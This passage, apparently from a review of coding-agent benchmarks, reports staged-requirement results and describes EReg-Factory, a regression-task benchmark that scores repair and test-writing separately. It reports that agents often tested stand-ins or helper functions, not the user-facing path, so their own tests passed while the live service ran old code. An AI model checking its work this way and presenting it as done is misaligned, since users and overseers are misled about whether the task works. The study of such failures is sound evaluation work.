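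When a request contained information that the agent could not have had earlier, the agent implemented it on the first try in 77.3% of cases. A lot of work can still be left unfinished, because the requirements accumulate. If each of four groups of requirements independently worked 77.3% of the time, all four would work together only 36% of the time. Later edits also break some things that worked before. Of the requirements that had passed and were tested again, 11.4% failed a later check.

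If a stage failed after the agent's first response, the agent received a report of the failure and could revise its code up to twice. Only 15.4% of these stages became fully correct. This standard is strict because every requirement so far has to pass, but only 20.9% of successful repairs to one requirement left another unmet. If agents had usually repaired the reported fault, many more stages would have recovered, so most of the difficulty seems to lie in making that repair at all. These stages are also harder than average, since the agent had already failed them once.

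Poor checking is one likely reason. Feng and colleagues found that in 75.3% of failed runs, the agent had not tested the feature the way a user would reach it, or had tested a helper function or stand-in instead. In one case, an internal routine passed the agent's own test while the live service kept using the old code.

Building in stages was still better than doing everything at once. Agents completed 40.3% of tasks when they got all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements came in stages, and 64.1% when they also got failure reports. Part of the gain from stages may come from extra information. The evaluator left out any request that the code already satisfied, so an agent that received a request could infer that something was missing. No runs started from reference code, so the study doesn't measure how much better agents would have done at a later stage if the earlier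 work had been correct.

### Scoring the two jobs separately

Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, avoid the question of starting points by keeping the stages separate. Their system, EReg-Factory, searches project histories for a change that introduced a bug and a later change that repaired it. It then rebuilds both versions and confirms that at least one of the developers' tests is fail-to-pass. Of 522 candidates from 11 Python projects, 172 passed all the checks, and the researchers chose 83 to test agents.

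Each bug is used for separate tasks in repairing the code, writing tests and finding the faulty lines. For the repair, the agent gets the faulty version and a description of the symptom, and hidden tests check its patch. For the tests, it gets a description of the correct behaviour and the change that introduced the bug. The researchers judge its tests by a rule like SWT-Bench's, using a repair they have already checked, but an import error doesn't count as detecting the bug. There is no combined score.

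| Agent | Successful repairs | Successful tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code | 68.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B in Codex | 47.0% | 77.1% |

The results are easy to interpret because a bad test can't mislead the repairer and a wrong repair can't make a bad test look correct. The Case B test, which expected `None` just as the agent's patch did, would fail here because the researchers run it on a correct repair. The best agent for repairs was not the best for tests, which a single chained score would probably have hidden. However, the scores don't show which job is harder, because the test writer gets more information than the repairer.

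The separate scores also don't show whether an agent would run its tests on its own patch, notice a failure, or respond to it sensibly. Given its two rates, GPT-5.6 Sol in Claude Code could have succeeded at both jobs on anywhere from 28.9% to 60.2% of the bugs. Counting the bugs on which both succeeded would give the exact figure, but that figure would still come from two unconnected runs. The tasks don't include any faulty earlier work either, which can matter a great deal, as Li and colleagues showed in SWE-Residual with patches inherited from other agents.

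The same 83 bugs would suit a replay experiment, since each already has a working environment, validated tests and a checked repair. An agent could repair each bug after writing its own tests in one run, and with the validated tests supplied in another. The difference in repair rate would measure how much working from its own tests hurts the agent. A 10-point difference would be only about eight bugs, so each condition would need several runs.
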